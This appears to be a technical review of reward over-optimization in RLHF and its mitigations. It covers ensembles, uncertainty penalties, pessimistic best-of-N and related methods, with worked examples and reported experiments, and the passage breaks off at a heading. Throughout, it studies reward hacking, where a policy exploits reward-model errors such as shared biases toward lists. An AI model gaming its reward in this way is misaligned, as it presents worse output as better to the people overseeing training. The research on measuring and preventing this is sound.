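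For example, eight members of an ensemble of ten might score a response 2 while the other two score it −1. The mean is then 1.4, the variance is 1.44 and the minimum is −1. (Hahami and colleagues divide by k − 1 to estimate the variance, which would give 1.6.) The last column below compares this response with a plainer one that all ten members score 1, assuming that the reference model assigns the two equal probability.

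| Rule | Score at β = 1 | Score at β = 0.25 | Probability relative to the plainer response at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.40 | 1.40 | 5 times as high |
| Pessimism, exact | 0.43 | −0.60 | about 600 times lower |
| Minimum | −1.00 | −1.00 | about 3,000 times lower |
| Pessimism, Gaussian | 0.68 | −1.48 | about 20,000 times lower |
| Optimism, exact | 1.79 | 1.94 | 44 times as high |
| Optimism, Gaussian | 2.12 | 4.28 | about 500,000 times as high |

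At β = 1, the adversary raises the weight on the two low scores from 20% to 83%. At β = 0.25, it puts almost all the weight on them, but the effective reward stays above −1 because the penalty for changing the weights adds 0.40. The Gaussian formula is too mild at β = 1 because it doesn't account for the skew in the scores. It is too harsh at β = 0.25, where it gives −1.48, which is below every member's score. The optimistic Gaussian formula gives 4.28 at the same β, more than twice the highest score.

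Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the Gaussian formula for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives poor estimates of the later terms in the expansion. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members. A single low outlier can dominate the exact formula at low β, but the formula's result always stays within the range of the members' scores. That seems a considerable advantage at the low β values developers often use.

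The recommended λ of 1/(2β) is also far from the value that worked in the 2023 experiments. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.5 in reinforcement learning with β = 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the policy and the adversary only for simplicity, and note that the two can differ. Their paper is theoretical and does not test which value works best.

### The 2023 experiments

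Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with open models. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the proxy reward models were Pythia models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. Each ensemble had five proxy models trained on the same 46,000 prompts with different random seeds. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

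For best-of-N, they drew up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, a KL divergence of about 8.4. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles achieved final gold scores about 30% higher than single models with clean labels and 75% higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean still led to over-optimization, but using the minimum or the variance penalty prevented it.

However, the three rules selected responses of similar quality. With noisy labels, the mean beat single reward models on 57.8% of prompts, the minimum on 58.3% and the variance penalty on 58.2%. Most of the benefit in best-of-N therefore came from using several models rather than from pessimism. Pessimism mattered more in reinforcement learning with the largest proxies, where the win rate was 56.2% for the mean and 63.1% for the variance penalty.

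The reinforcement learning runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss in gold score. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimization required β = 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

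The ensemble members' disagreement during training helps explain the result. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores rose about 2.5-fold when PPO maximized the mean score, but only about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. The policy trained on the mean was moving toward responses that some members overrated. In longer runs of 10,000 steps, the gold score stayed stable under the ensemble methods, and Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles remove the need to stop training early.

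These results may overstate how well pessimism works. Reversing labels at random spreads errors evenly over the data, whereas people tend to disagree about particular kinds of responses. Random errors are also the most likely to affect members differently, and no rule for combining scores can detect a mistake every member makes.

### What a weaker KL penalty could do to diversity

Coste and colleagues did not measure output diversity, and their results could mean that it rose or fell. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.01 makes the optimal policy 20 times as sensitive to differences in reward. If the pessimistic scores of two equally good and equally likely responses differ by 0.1, the split between them goes from 62–38 to about 22,000 to 1.

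A weaker penalty can also let the policy move further from the reference model, which has often lost much of its variety in supervised fine-tuning. If the reference model produces one answer 98% of the time and another 2% of the time, the rarer answer needs a reward 0.78 higher to become equally likely at β = 0.2, but only 0.04 higher at β = 0.01. This gain in diversity is fragile, since at β = 0.01 a reward 0.1 higher would make the rarer answer about 450 times as likely as the other.

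Longer training is another risk, since diversity tends to keep falling during reinforcement learning. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* split the training data by reward and found that, after one epoch of training, the high-reward group had much lower first-token entropy than the low-reward group. If pessimism lets developers train for longer without over-optimizing, the policy has more time to concentrate on high-reward answers, even if those answers really are good.

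Pessimism may, however, prevent a collapse onto one bad formula. Coste and colleagues print long, highly repetitive sample answers from policies trained on single reward models. When asked for the airport nearest Seattle, one such policy wrote several times that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty gave a more varied answer, but on a question about cloud computing it repeatedly mentioned quick and easy access to data. These samples show repetition within an answer but not how much a policy's answers to the same prompt differ.

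The formula for the optimal policy may also predict diversity poorly here, because Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty reduced diversity among outputs for the same prompt. Testing whether pessimism with a weak penalty preserves diversity would require comparing policies with similar gold scores and measuring diversity across many samples per prompt.

### One worst case for the whole policy

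The minimum and the variance penalty apply separately to each response. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) argue that this is more pessimistic than necessary. Their method, AdvPO, looks for the single plausible reward function under which the policy as a whole does worst, and trains the policy to do well under that function.

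Suppose one plausible reward function gives response A a reward of 1 and response B a reward of 0, and another does the reverse. Taking the minimum for each response gives both a score of 0, so no mixture of the two is better than any other. If the adversary must instead choose one function for the whole policy, always answering A earns 0 in the worst case, while answering A and B equally often earns 0.5 under either function, so this kind of pessimism can favor variety.

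AdvPO defines the plausible reward functions through the weights of the reward model's last layer. It allows any weights within a certain distance of the trained ones, measured so that they can move furthest in directions that the training data cover poorly. It also subtracts the score of a set of reference responses, such as answers that people preferred. Solving for the worst weights lowers the policy's average reward by

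b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g),

where b sets how far the weights may move, M summarizes the embeddings in the training data, and g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. Two unusual styles that depart from the reference average in opposite directions cancel in g and cost nothing together, whereas a separate penalty on each response would charge for both. However, the average runs over prompts as well as responses. The policy could hedge by using one style for half the prompts and the other style for the rest, without varying its answers to any one prompt.

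Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPO with 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses in both orders, and three people judged the pairs where its two judgments conflicted or it rated the responses as tied. AdvPO won 31% of the dialogue comparisons against ordinary PPO and lost 20%. On summaries, it won 75% and lost 18%. It also beat a method that used the same uncertainty estimate but penalized each response separately, by 36% to 24.5% on dialogue and 67% to 30% on summaries.

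Much of this advantage comes from the reference responses. On summaries, AdvPO with reference responses beat AdvPO without them by 74% to 17%, but it beat a version of PPO that also used them by only 55% to 39%. Reference responses may reduce diversity, because they steer the policy toward the average embedding of one set of answers. Zhang and colleagues did not measure diversity, so the hedging effect in the example is still a prediction.

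A penalty based on embeddings can also act on each response separately. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) interprets its regularizer as a pessimistic penalty of this kind. The penalty grows with a response's distance from the average response of the supervised fine-tuned model, and distance counts more in directions where that model's responses vary little. Departures in opposite directions do not cancel here, so every response far from the average is penalized.

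### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments have been less favorable to simple ensemble rules. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The policy still over-optimized against ensembles of four, with either the minimum or the variance penalty. They argue that all the members can overrate responses unlike their training data, and that penalizing disagreement also distorts the scores of familiar responses, which the reward model already judged reliably.

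Their alternative, BSPO, trains the reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token in its own preference data. A token counts as supported if, based on that data, it could come next at that point in a response. BSPO assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and leaves the reward for supported ones unchanged. The reward model was less reliable when responses contained unsupported tokens, matching the gold model's preferences in 58.1% of comparisons, compared with 75.9% when responses contained only supported tokens.

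BSPO avoided over-optimization at greater KL distances from the starting policy than an ordinary KL penalty did, and achieved the highest gold reward of the methods tested. It does not penalize distance itself, so the policy can use any variety that the preference data support. However, a single unsupported token makes the whole response unsupported.

In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) score sets of responses instead of reducing the ensemble to one score per response. Their method, ROSA, samples a set of responses, takes the best score in the set under each plausible reward function, and averages these best scores. In the example with responses A and B, a policy that always answers A earns 0.5 on average with sets of two, because only one of the two functions favors A. A policy that answers A and B equally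 often earns 0.75, because the response each function favors has a 75% chance of being in the set. The optimal policy therefore gives varied responses without a separate bonus for diversity.

They tested ROSA on mathematics problems with panels of eight judges, in which six, three or one had the right answer. Each judge scored a response 1 if it matched the judge's own answer and 0 otherwise. ROSA was more robust to the judges' errors than ordinary training, and than training on the minimum of their scores or on the mean minus the standard deviation. On unseen problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, it also achieved higher pass@k, which rises with both skill and variety.

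The test is hard for pessimism. If even one judge has a wrong answer, no response can satisfy all eight, so the minimum is always 0 and the policy learns nothing from it. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean also fails when most judges are wrong. With three correct judges, the right answer has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48, for a score of about −0.11. An answer that every judge rejects scores 0, so the penalty ranks it above the correct answer.

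Pessimism has done better in best-of-N on problems with a single correct answer. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, replaced the ensemble with a small network that predicts the reward model's internal features. They trained it on ordinary responses from the policy, so a large prediction error marks a response as atypical. They put the reward and the error on a common scale by standardizing each to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

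On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, selecting from 512 samples per problem by reward alone gave 71.5% accuracy. Subtracting the error penalty raised this to 81.1%. In a separate comparison, accuracy was not very sensitive to the penalty's weight, staying at about 80% or higher when the penalty made up 60% to 100% of the combined score.

At 100%, the method ignores the reward and returns the most typical response. On GSM8K this was nearly as accurate as the best combination, and on two harder test sets it was more accurate. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy with 512 samples was 1.7% for the reward alone, 11.0% for the combination and 22.1% for the penalty alone. Much of the benefit in these tests therefore came from preferring typical responses. That works well when the model's typical answer is likely to be correct, but it penalizes unusual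 answers even when they are just as good.

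## What the penalty does to unusual but good responses

An uncertainty penalty is meant to stop responses that exploit the reward model's errors, but it may also suppress good responses that are merely unusual. Labelers mostly compare responses sampled from language models, so responses that models seldom write are rare in preference data. When a reward model has been trained on few responses of some kind, its scores for them are uncertain. The penalty grows with that uncertainty, so it should be large for unusual responses whatever their quality.

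At least one method, UP-RLHF, relies on this link between rarity and uncertainty. Zhai and colleagues derive its penalty from an objective that keeps the policy close to π_D, the distribution that produced the responses in the preference data. They cannot compute π_D, because those responses may come from several language models and from people, so they use the reward model's uncertainty instead, assuming it is high where π_D is low. They therefore intended the penalty to grow as responses get rarer.

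*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that too much pessimism leads to underestimating high-quality policies, so training excludes them. Dai and colleagues similarly say that taking the minimum of an ensemble can reduce performance because it is so conservative.

This argument can fail, however, because a response can be rare without being hard to score. A model may rarely answer physics questions in verse, but if the preference data include plenty of verse and physics, the members of an ensemble may well give such an answer similar scores. The link between rarity and the penalty also depends on the estimator. In PURM, the method of Sun and colleagues, an unusual response that scores far above the policy's recent responses can get a small penalty.

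### The change in odds between two responses

Even a large penalty has no effect if competing responses receive the same one. The formula for the optimal policy shows this. With a reward of μ − λσ², where μ is the mean score and σ² the variance, the optimal policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((μ(y) − λσ²(y))/β) / Z.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives the same form with the standard deviation in place of the variance. Dividing the probability of response A by that of response B cancels Z, and taking logarithms gives

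log(π*(A)/π*(B)) = log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) + (μ_A − μ_B)/β − λ(σ_A² − σ_B²)/β.

Only the last term comes from the penalty, which therefore changes the log-odds between A and B by

−λ(σ_A² − σ_B²)/β.

This term does not include true quality. If the variances are equal, the term is zero and the odds stay the same, however uncertain the reward model is about both responses. For example, if a prompt asks for a poem in a newly invented form, every plausible response may be about equally unfamiliar, so the penalty would have little effect on the choice among them. The penalty has the most effect on prompts where some plausible responses are familiar and others are not.

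Any constant added to every response's penalty cancels in the same way. Zhai and colleagues subtract the average uncertainty of earlier samples from each response's uncertainty, which keeps the penalties centered on zero but does not change the relative odds of two responses to the same prompt.

The effect depends strongly on β. Hahami and colleagues recommend λ = 1/(2β), which makes the change in log-odds −(σ_A² − σ_B²)/(2β²), so halving β quadruples it. If A's variance is 0.9 higher than B's, the penalty cuts the odds of A relative to B to about a sixth of their original value at β = 0.5, and to about 1/1,300 at β = 0.25.

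An unusual response can offset the penalty with a higher mean score. It keeps the odds it had against its competitor in the reference model if its mean exceeds the competitor's by λ(σ_A² − σ_B²). With λ = 1 and the same variances, that difference is 0.9, which corresponds to winning 71% of comparisons in the Bradley-Terry model. If raters prefer the unusual response only 62% of the time, the difference is 0.5, and training with the penalty makes the response rarer relative to its competitor than it was before training.

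Collecting more comparisons can also reduce the penalty. Liu and colleagues use a pessimistic version of best-of-N, which selects the response whose confidence interval has the highest lower bound, and report that it outperforms ordinary best-of-N. With their intervals, four times as many comparisons halve the penalty. But more comparisons help unusual responses only if they include similar responses, and a pessimistic policy may seldom produce such responses.

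The odds between two responses do not determine how often either appears, because other responses also compete for probability. Suppose a developer raises λ slightly. The term −λσ²(y)/β lowers the logarithm of a response's probability at a rate of σ²(y)/β. At the same time, log Z falls at a rate of σ̄²/β, where σ̄² is the average variance of the responses the policy produces, and this raises every response's probability. The net rate of change in log π*(y) is

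(σ̄² − σ²(y))/β.

A stronger penalty therefore raises a response's probability as long as its variance is below the policy's current average. If the policy has moved toward exploits with very high variance, a stronger penalty can make an unusual good response more likely, even while making it less likely relative to common ones.

### An example with an exploit

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a common good answer, an unusual answer that is somewhat better, and an exploit that the reward model badly overrates. The table uses β = 0.5 and λ = 1, which satisfies λ = 1/(2β).

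| Response | Reference probability | Mean reward | Variance | Reward after penalty | Probability without penalty | Probability with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common good answer | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Unusual good answer | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Exploit | 0.05 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

Without the penalty, the exploit makes up most of the output. The penalty nearly eliminates it, but almost all of the freed probability goes to the common answer. The unusual answer falls from 10% to 8%, which is about half its share in the reference model, even though its mean reward is higher than that of the common answer, which is also good. Entropy falls from 0.81 to 0.38 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

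With a worse exploit, the penalty raises entropy instead of lowering it. Suppose the exploit's reward has a mean of 4.0 and a variance of 3.5. Without the penalty, the exploit makes up 94% of the output, and entropy is 0.25 nats. Its penalized reward is again 0.5, so the penalized policy is the same as before. The penalty therefore raises entropy from 0.25 to 0.38 nats and the unusual answer's share of the output from 2% to 8%.

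In both cases, the odds of the unusual answer relative to the common one fall to about a sixth of their previous value. Entropy over the two good answers alone falls from 0.64 to 0.27 nats. Pessimism can therefore restore variety that an exploit had destroyed while still reducing variety among good responses. Total entropy alone would show a loss of diversity in the first case and a gain in the second, even though the effect on the good answers is identical.

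A weaker penalty would leave the unusual answer with more probability. In the first case, the policy's average variance without a penalty is 1.86, compared with 1.0 for the unusual answer, so the answer gains probability at first as λ rises. It peaks at about 14% when λ is near 0.36, but the exploit still makes up about a third of the output there. Raising λ further reduces the probability of both the exploit and the unusual answer.

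Subtracting the standard deviation, with λ = 1, involves a similar compromise. The unusual answer's odds relative to the common one fall to about a quarter instead of a sixth, but the exploit still makes up 19% of the output.

Average quality can rise even as the penalty makes good unusual responses rarer. Suppose the exploit is worthless and the mean rewards of the two good answers are correct. In the first case, the penalty then raises the average true quality of the output from 0.36 to 1.01, even though the better of the two good answers becomes rarer. Experiments that report only average gold reward, including those of Zhai and colleagues, could show the same improvement whether or not good unusual responses disappeared.

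The loss occurs because the penalty also lowers the scores of good responses. If it applied only to the exploit, the common answer would make up 65% of the output, the unusual answer 33% and the exploit 1.5%. Average quality would be 1.15 and entropy 0.71 nats, both higher than with a penalty on all three. To penalize only the exploit, a developer needs an uncertainty estimate that is high for overrated responses but not for good responses that are unfamiliar.

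### Caution in best-of-N sampling

The best-of-N method of Yu and colleagues is the clearest example of a penalty on unfamiliar responses. It subtracts a small network's prediction error from the reward. They call this approach caution, in contrast to curiosity, which rewards a model for novelty.

The network learns to predict the output of the tenth layer of a frozen reward model. It trains on answers that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave to GSM8K training problems, using at most 5,000 examples and no information about which answers were correct. A low prediction error therefore means that a response resembles the policy's usual output, not that the reward model scores it accurately.

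Yu and colleagues' tests of the design support this reading. A predictor with the reward model's own architecture reproduced the target about twice as well as simplified versions did, but led to slightly worse selections. They explain that it had also learned to predict the features of unusual responses well, so its error no longer distinguished them. The target also matters. When they used a random network's features instead of the reward model's, a standard technique in exploration research, accuracy with the largest number of samples never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution.

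They tested caution on GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 harder mathematics problems) and BigBench-Hard, without retraining the predictor for the two harder sets. Each cell below gives the peak accuracy over all values of N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Test set | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
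| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Yu and colleagues say the penalty alone succeeded on the two harder sets because the reward model is weak. They say the model follows misleading patterns on problems much harder than those it was trained on.

How familiar a response counts as appears to depend largely on its format. The GSM8K prompts asked for the final answer after four hash marks. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, incorrect answer without the hash marks first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another problem, a short, correct answer in the requested format rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues also observe that most responses to easy problems contain the correct answer but some do not follow the format, and that the penalty filters those out. Part of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from selecting correctly formatted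 answers rather than better-reasoned ones.

That preference is useful when the prompt specifies a format. On a request for a story, where no format is required, the same penalty would favor the policy's usual style, and it would be hard for a high reward to offset it. In the comparison of weights, accuracy at N = 512 was highest when the penalty made up 80% of the combined score. Reward and error are on the same standardized scale, so at that weight a response whose error is one standard deviation higher needs a reward four standard deviations higher to tie. The highest of 512 draws from a normal distribution is typically only about three standard deviations above the mean.

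The tests could not detect a loss of good alternatives, because they measure only accuracy on problems that each have one correct answer. Suppose the policy solves a problem by algebra 90% of the time and by a diagram 10% of the time, and both methods are sound. A selector that always returns the algebra is as accurate as one that sometimes returns the diagram. On open-ended tasks, discarding the rarer approach could matter a great deal.

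Yu and colleagues also prove that caution outperforms ordinary best-of-N in a simplified setting, by a margin that grows at least in proportion to √(log N). The proof assumes that the reward model is correct about familiar features and that unfamiliar features have no effect on true quality. Suppose clarity is familiar, dialect is not, and the reward model adds the two. A response with clarity 1 and dialect 2 gets a reward of 3, and a penalty of 2 for the dialect lowers it to 1. That matches the response's true quality if readers don't care about dialect, but if they value it as much as the reward model does, the true quality is 3 and the penalized score is too low. The theorem excludes this second case by assumption, so it shows that caution can stop exploits but doesn't show that caution spares good unusual responses.

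### Limiting how much a rare response can gain

Caution adjusts the score of each response, whereas Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit how far the distribution of selected responses can move from the reference model. Their analysis helps explain why rare good responses are hard to protect. They measure a reward model's error as ε², the average squared difference between its scores and the true rewards over responses sampled from the reference model. Rare responses contribute little to this average. With ε = 0.1, the reward model could be wrong by a full point about a response that appears 1% of the time, provided it were exactly right about all the others.

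No selection method can fully overcome this by drawing more samples. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, every method falls short of a good policy by at least

√(C · ε²)/4,

where C measures how rare that policy's responses are under the reference model. For a policy that always gives one response with reference probability p, C is 1/p. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 when C is 16 and 0.25 when C is 100. Part of the disadvantage of rare good responses therefore comes from the reward model's limited accuracy, because no method can reliably tell them from exploits using only those scores and the reference model. A less pessimistic method would select more of both.

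The proposed algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average squared difference between π/π_ref and 1. This penalty grows much faster than KL when the policy makes a rare response many times more likely. The optimal policy becomes

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r(y) − τ)/β),

where τ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add to one. A response's probability now grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the threshold, instead of exponentially. The algorithm draws N responses, estimates τ from their scores, and then accepts responses at random with probabilities proportional to the factor in the formula. Repeated runs can therefore return different answers to the same prompt even when N is very large, whereas best-of-N settles on the highest-scoring ones.

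In the example with three responses, β = 0.5 gives τ = 0.675. The common answer makes up 52% of the output, the unusual answer 25% and the exploit 23%. Raising β to 2 changes these shares to 73%, 17% and 10%. (The values of β are not directly comparable with those for a KL penalty, because the two divergences have different scales.) In both cases, the unusual answer is more common than in the reference model, because the factor never decreases as the reward rises, whereas the variance penalty made it less common. But the exploit also benefits from its high score, and its share is much larger than it was under the variance penalty.

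This approach is also conservative in limiting how much any response's probability can increase. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, no response can become more than about 11 times as likely as in the reference model. An excellent answer with a reference probability of 0.1% can rise to about 1% at most, even if the reward model scores it correctly. A KL penalty with the same β would allow a factor of up to about 22,000, both for good answers and for responses that exploit the reward model.

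Yu and colleagues call the method overly conservative for this reason. They argue that it restrains all unfamiliar responses equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them, and so rejects some better responses that are only slightly unusual. Adam Block is an author of both papers, so he is partly criticizing his own work. The criticism of the limit seems fair, but caution has a related problem. It varies its penalty by how atypical each response is, which is only a rough guide to whether the reward model has overrated that response. Neither paper reports how varied the selected responses are.

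Huang and colleagues also tested questions with right or wrong answers, taken from GSM8K, from a larger set of competition mathematics problems, and from the mathematics and chemistry parts of a general knowledge test. They compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-N at N = 8,192, using four reward models. With the smallest reward model and the language model Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to the reference model, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%.

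Many of the differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect the tasks are responsible, because their theory predicts that best-of-N does nearly as well when every answer is either right or wrong. They expect that finer measures, such as grading each proof as well as its final answer, could give a different result. Such measures would also be a better test of what happens to unusual but good responses, provided they gave credit to more than one sound approach.

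### Direct measurements of diversity

No published study appears to have compared the diversity of a language model's outputs with and without an uncertainty penalty while keeping the rest of the training the same. The ROSA experiments come close because they compared pass@k for policies trained with and without pessimism, but pass@k also rises when a model gets better at the task. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tracks diversity during training, but it uses a bonus for uncertainty instead of a penalty. The suspicion that the penalty reduces diversity in language models therefore rests on the formula, on what researchers say about their own methods, and on indirect evidence, such as signs that pessimistic training favors familiar formats.

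The closest direct measurement comes from image generation. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model. They argue that a KL penalty is necessary only for images that the reward overrates, so they apply it to the roughly 10% of images in each batch with the most uncertain rewards. Like a penalty that subtracts uncertainty from the reward, this one depends on disagreement among reward models, but it pulls the flagged images back toward the reference model.

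The model was trained on two tasks: GenEval, which rewards images that show the right objects in the right numbers and positions, and a task that rewards legible text. Diversity is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of images in a group, apparently multiplied by 100.

| Training | GenEval score | Diversity | Text score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.63 | 21.84 | 0.58 | 21.84 |
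| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 15.91 | 0.92 | 19.37 |
| KL penalty on all images | 0.81 | 21.73 | 0.86 | 21.32 |
| KL penalty on uncertain images | 0.95 | 19.98 | 0.91 | 19.89 |

On GenEval, the selective penalty prevented about two-thirds of the diversity loss seen in training without a penalty, and it did not lower the task score. On the text task it prevented only about a fifth of the loss, a difference of 0.52 points that may be noise, since He and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores. Penalizing all images preserved more diversity on both tasks but clearly lowered the task score. These results fit the example with the stronger exploit, in which a penalty preserves variety by preventing a collapse.

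The comparison does not isolate the effect of uncertainty, because the selective version used a KL weight of 0.04 and the uniform version used 0.01. The selective version also reset the reference model to the current policy from time to time, which let the policy drift further from the original model and may have reduced the diversity of its outputs.

The uncertainty measure used by He and colleagues may also penalize fewer unusual outputs than an ensemble's variance would. They calculate the share of other images in the batch that an image beats under the training reward, then subtract the average share it beats under two auxiliary reward models. If an image beats 95% of the others under the training reward but only 35% on average under the auxiliary models, its uncertainty is 0.60. If the training reward ranks an image low and the auxiliary models rank it high, its uncertainty is negative.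 Variance would be high in both cases, but this measure is high only when the training reward may have scored the image too high. It could still be high for an unusual image that deserves its score, because one of the auxiliary models predicts aesthetic ratings and may score conventional pictures higher.

The diversity scores count any difference between images, so they do not show whether good unusual images survived. A counting test in the same paper gives some evidence. He et al. trained models on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the original model drew correctly only 1% of the time. A model trained without a KL penalty succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 27% for a penalty of 0.01 on all images and 9% for a penalty of 0.04. The stronger penalty therefore came with far fewer images that were correct but rare in the original model. This may partly reflect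 slower learning, because the model with the 0.04 penalty also did much worse on the counts it had trained on (41%, compared with 77% without a penalty).

The full GARDO method reached 38% on ten objects and matched the unpenalized model's 77% on the training counts. But GARDO combines a selective penalty with extra weight for good images that differ from the others in their group, so this result does not show that the penalty alone protects rare correct outputs. On GenEval, adding the extra weight raised diversity from 19.98 to 24.95, above the original model's 21.84.

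## When all members of an ensemble make the same mistake

An ensemble penalty works only if the members disagree about the responses they overrate. If all five members overrate bulleted lists by the same amount, their scores for a list match, the penalty is zero, and the policy can gain reward by answering every prompt with a list.

### Shared and individual errors

Write member j's score for a response as

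r_j = q + c + u_j,

where q is the response's true quality, c is the error that all members share, and u_j is the error of member j alone. Suppose each member's total error has variance σ² across the responses to a prompt, and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. (Here σ² describes the size of one member's error, whereas in the earlier formulas it described the spread of the members' scores.) If the parts are independent, the shared part has variance ρσ² and each individual part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging k members leaves c as it was and divides the variance of the individual part by k, so the error of the mean has variance

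ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k.

Subtracting the ensemble's mean score from a member's score cancels both q and c. The variance of the members' scores therefore depends only on individual errors, and on average it equals (1 − ρ)σ² · (k − 1)/k. Afrin and Shihab (2026) derive both formulas in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. The table gives the formulas' values for σ² = 1.

| Correlation ρ | Error variance of the mean, five members | Error variance of the mean, very many members | Average disagreement, five members |
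|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

At ρ = 0.8, the members disagree a quarter as much as at ρ = 0.2, but the error variance of their mean is more than twice as large. For five members, the disagreement and the error variance of the mean always add up to σ². So among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one with the least disagreement has the least accurate mean.

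No statistic computed from the scores can recover the error that all members share. Suppose all five members score a list 2 and a paragraph 1. The list may be better by 1, or the two may be equally good and every member overrates lists by 1. The scores are identical in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that if any function of the response is added to the true quality q and subtracted from every member's error, no score changes.

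If the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, an ensemble's mean score in best-of-N sampling overstates the quality of the selected response by at most √(2v log N) on average, where v is the error variance of the mean. The bound excludes any constant offset for the prompt, which doesn't affect the choice. With N = 64 and an error variance of σ² = 1 for each model, the bound is 2.88 for a single model. Averaging five models lowers it to 1.73 when the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.2, but only to 2.64 when ρ = 0.8.

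*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for KL-penalized training. Consider the policy that is optimal for the mean score of an ensemble with k members. As k grows, its true reward approaches that of a policy optimized for the average of all the reward models the training process could produce, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. If that average is biased, the policy ends up optimal for the biased reward. A format that every member overrates therefore keeps its advantage over an equally good alternative, however large the ensemble is.

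### The T5 experiments of 2023

The main experiment on shared errors in reward models comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who published it in 2023 and revised it in 2024. They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in their random seed, which changed the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

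The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are factually consistent with a source document. For the first two, the reward models learned from human preference pairs. For the third, they learned from a dataset of text pairs labeled by whether one text follows from the other.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The largest ones predicted 71.4% of human choices between summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. But when selecting the best of 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time, on both the summary and the assistant task. The response one model chose also scored highly with models from the same pretraining run, but much lower with models from other runs. Reward models from one pretraining run therefore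 share errors that models from other runs lack, so an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed misses those errors.

The researchers compared two kinds of five-member ensemble, one with different pretraining seeds and one with different fine-tuning seeds. In best-of-N on Reddit summaries, with the largest reward models and the mean of their scores, the selected summaries beat ordinary outputs of the fine-tuned policy at these rates:

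| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3% |
| Ensemble, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Ensemble, different pretraining seeds | 90% |

The judge was an even larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a Google model that had not been trained on that data. PaLM 2 also rated the pretraining-seed ensemble higher on summaries, but its ratings of the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on the assistant task. Single models were significantly worse on both tasks. In reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's ratings showed more over-optimization than the T5 judge's did.

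These results are less favorable to ensembles than those of Coste and colleagues, probably in part because the labels differ. The only label noise in their gold-model experiment was random, whereas human labels can have a systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers, that every member learns.

### What the ensembles missed

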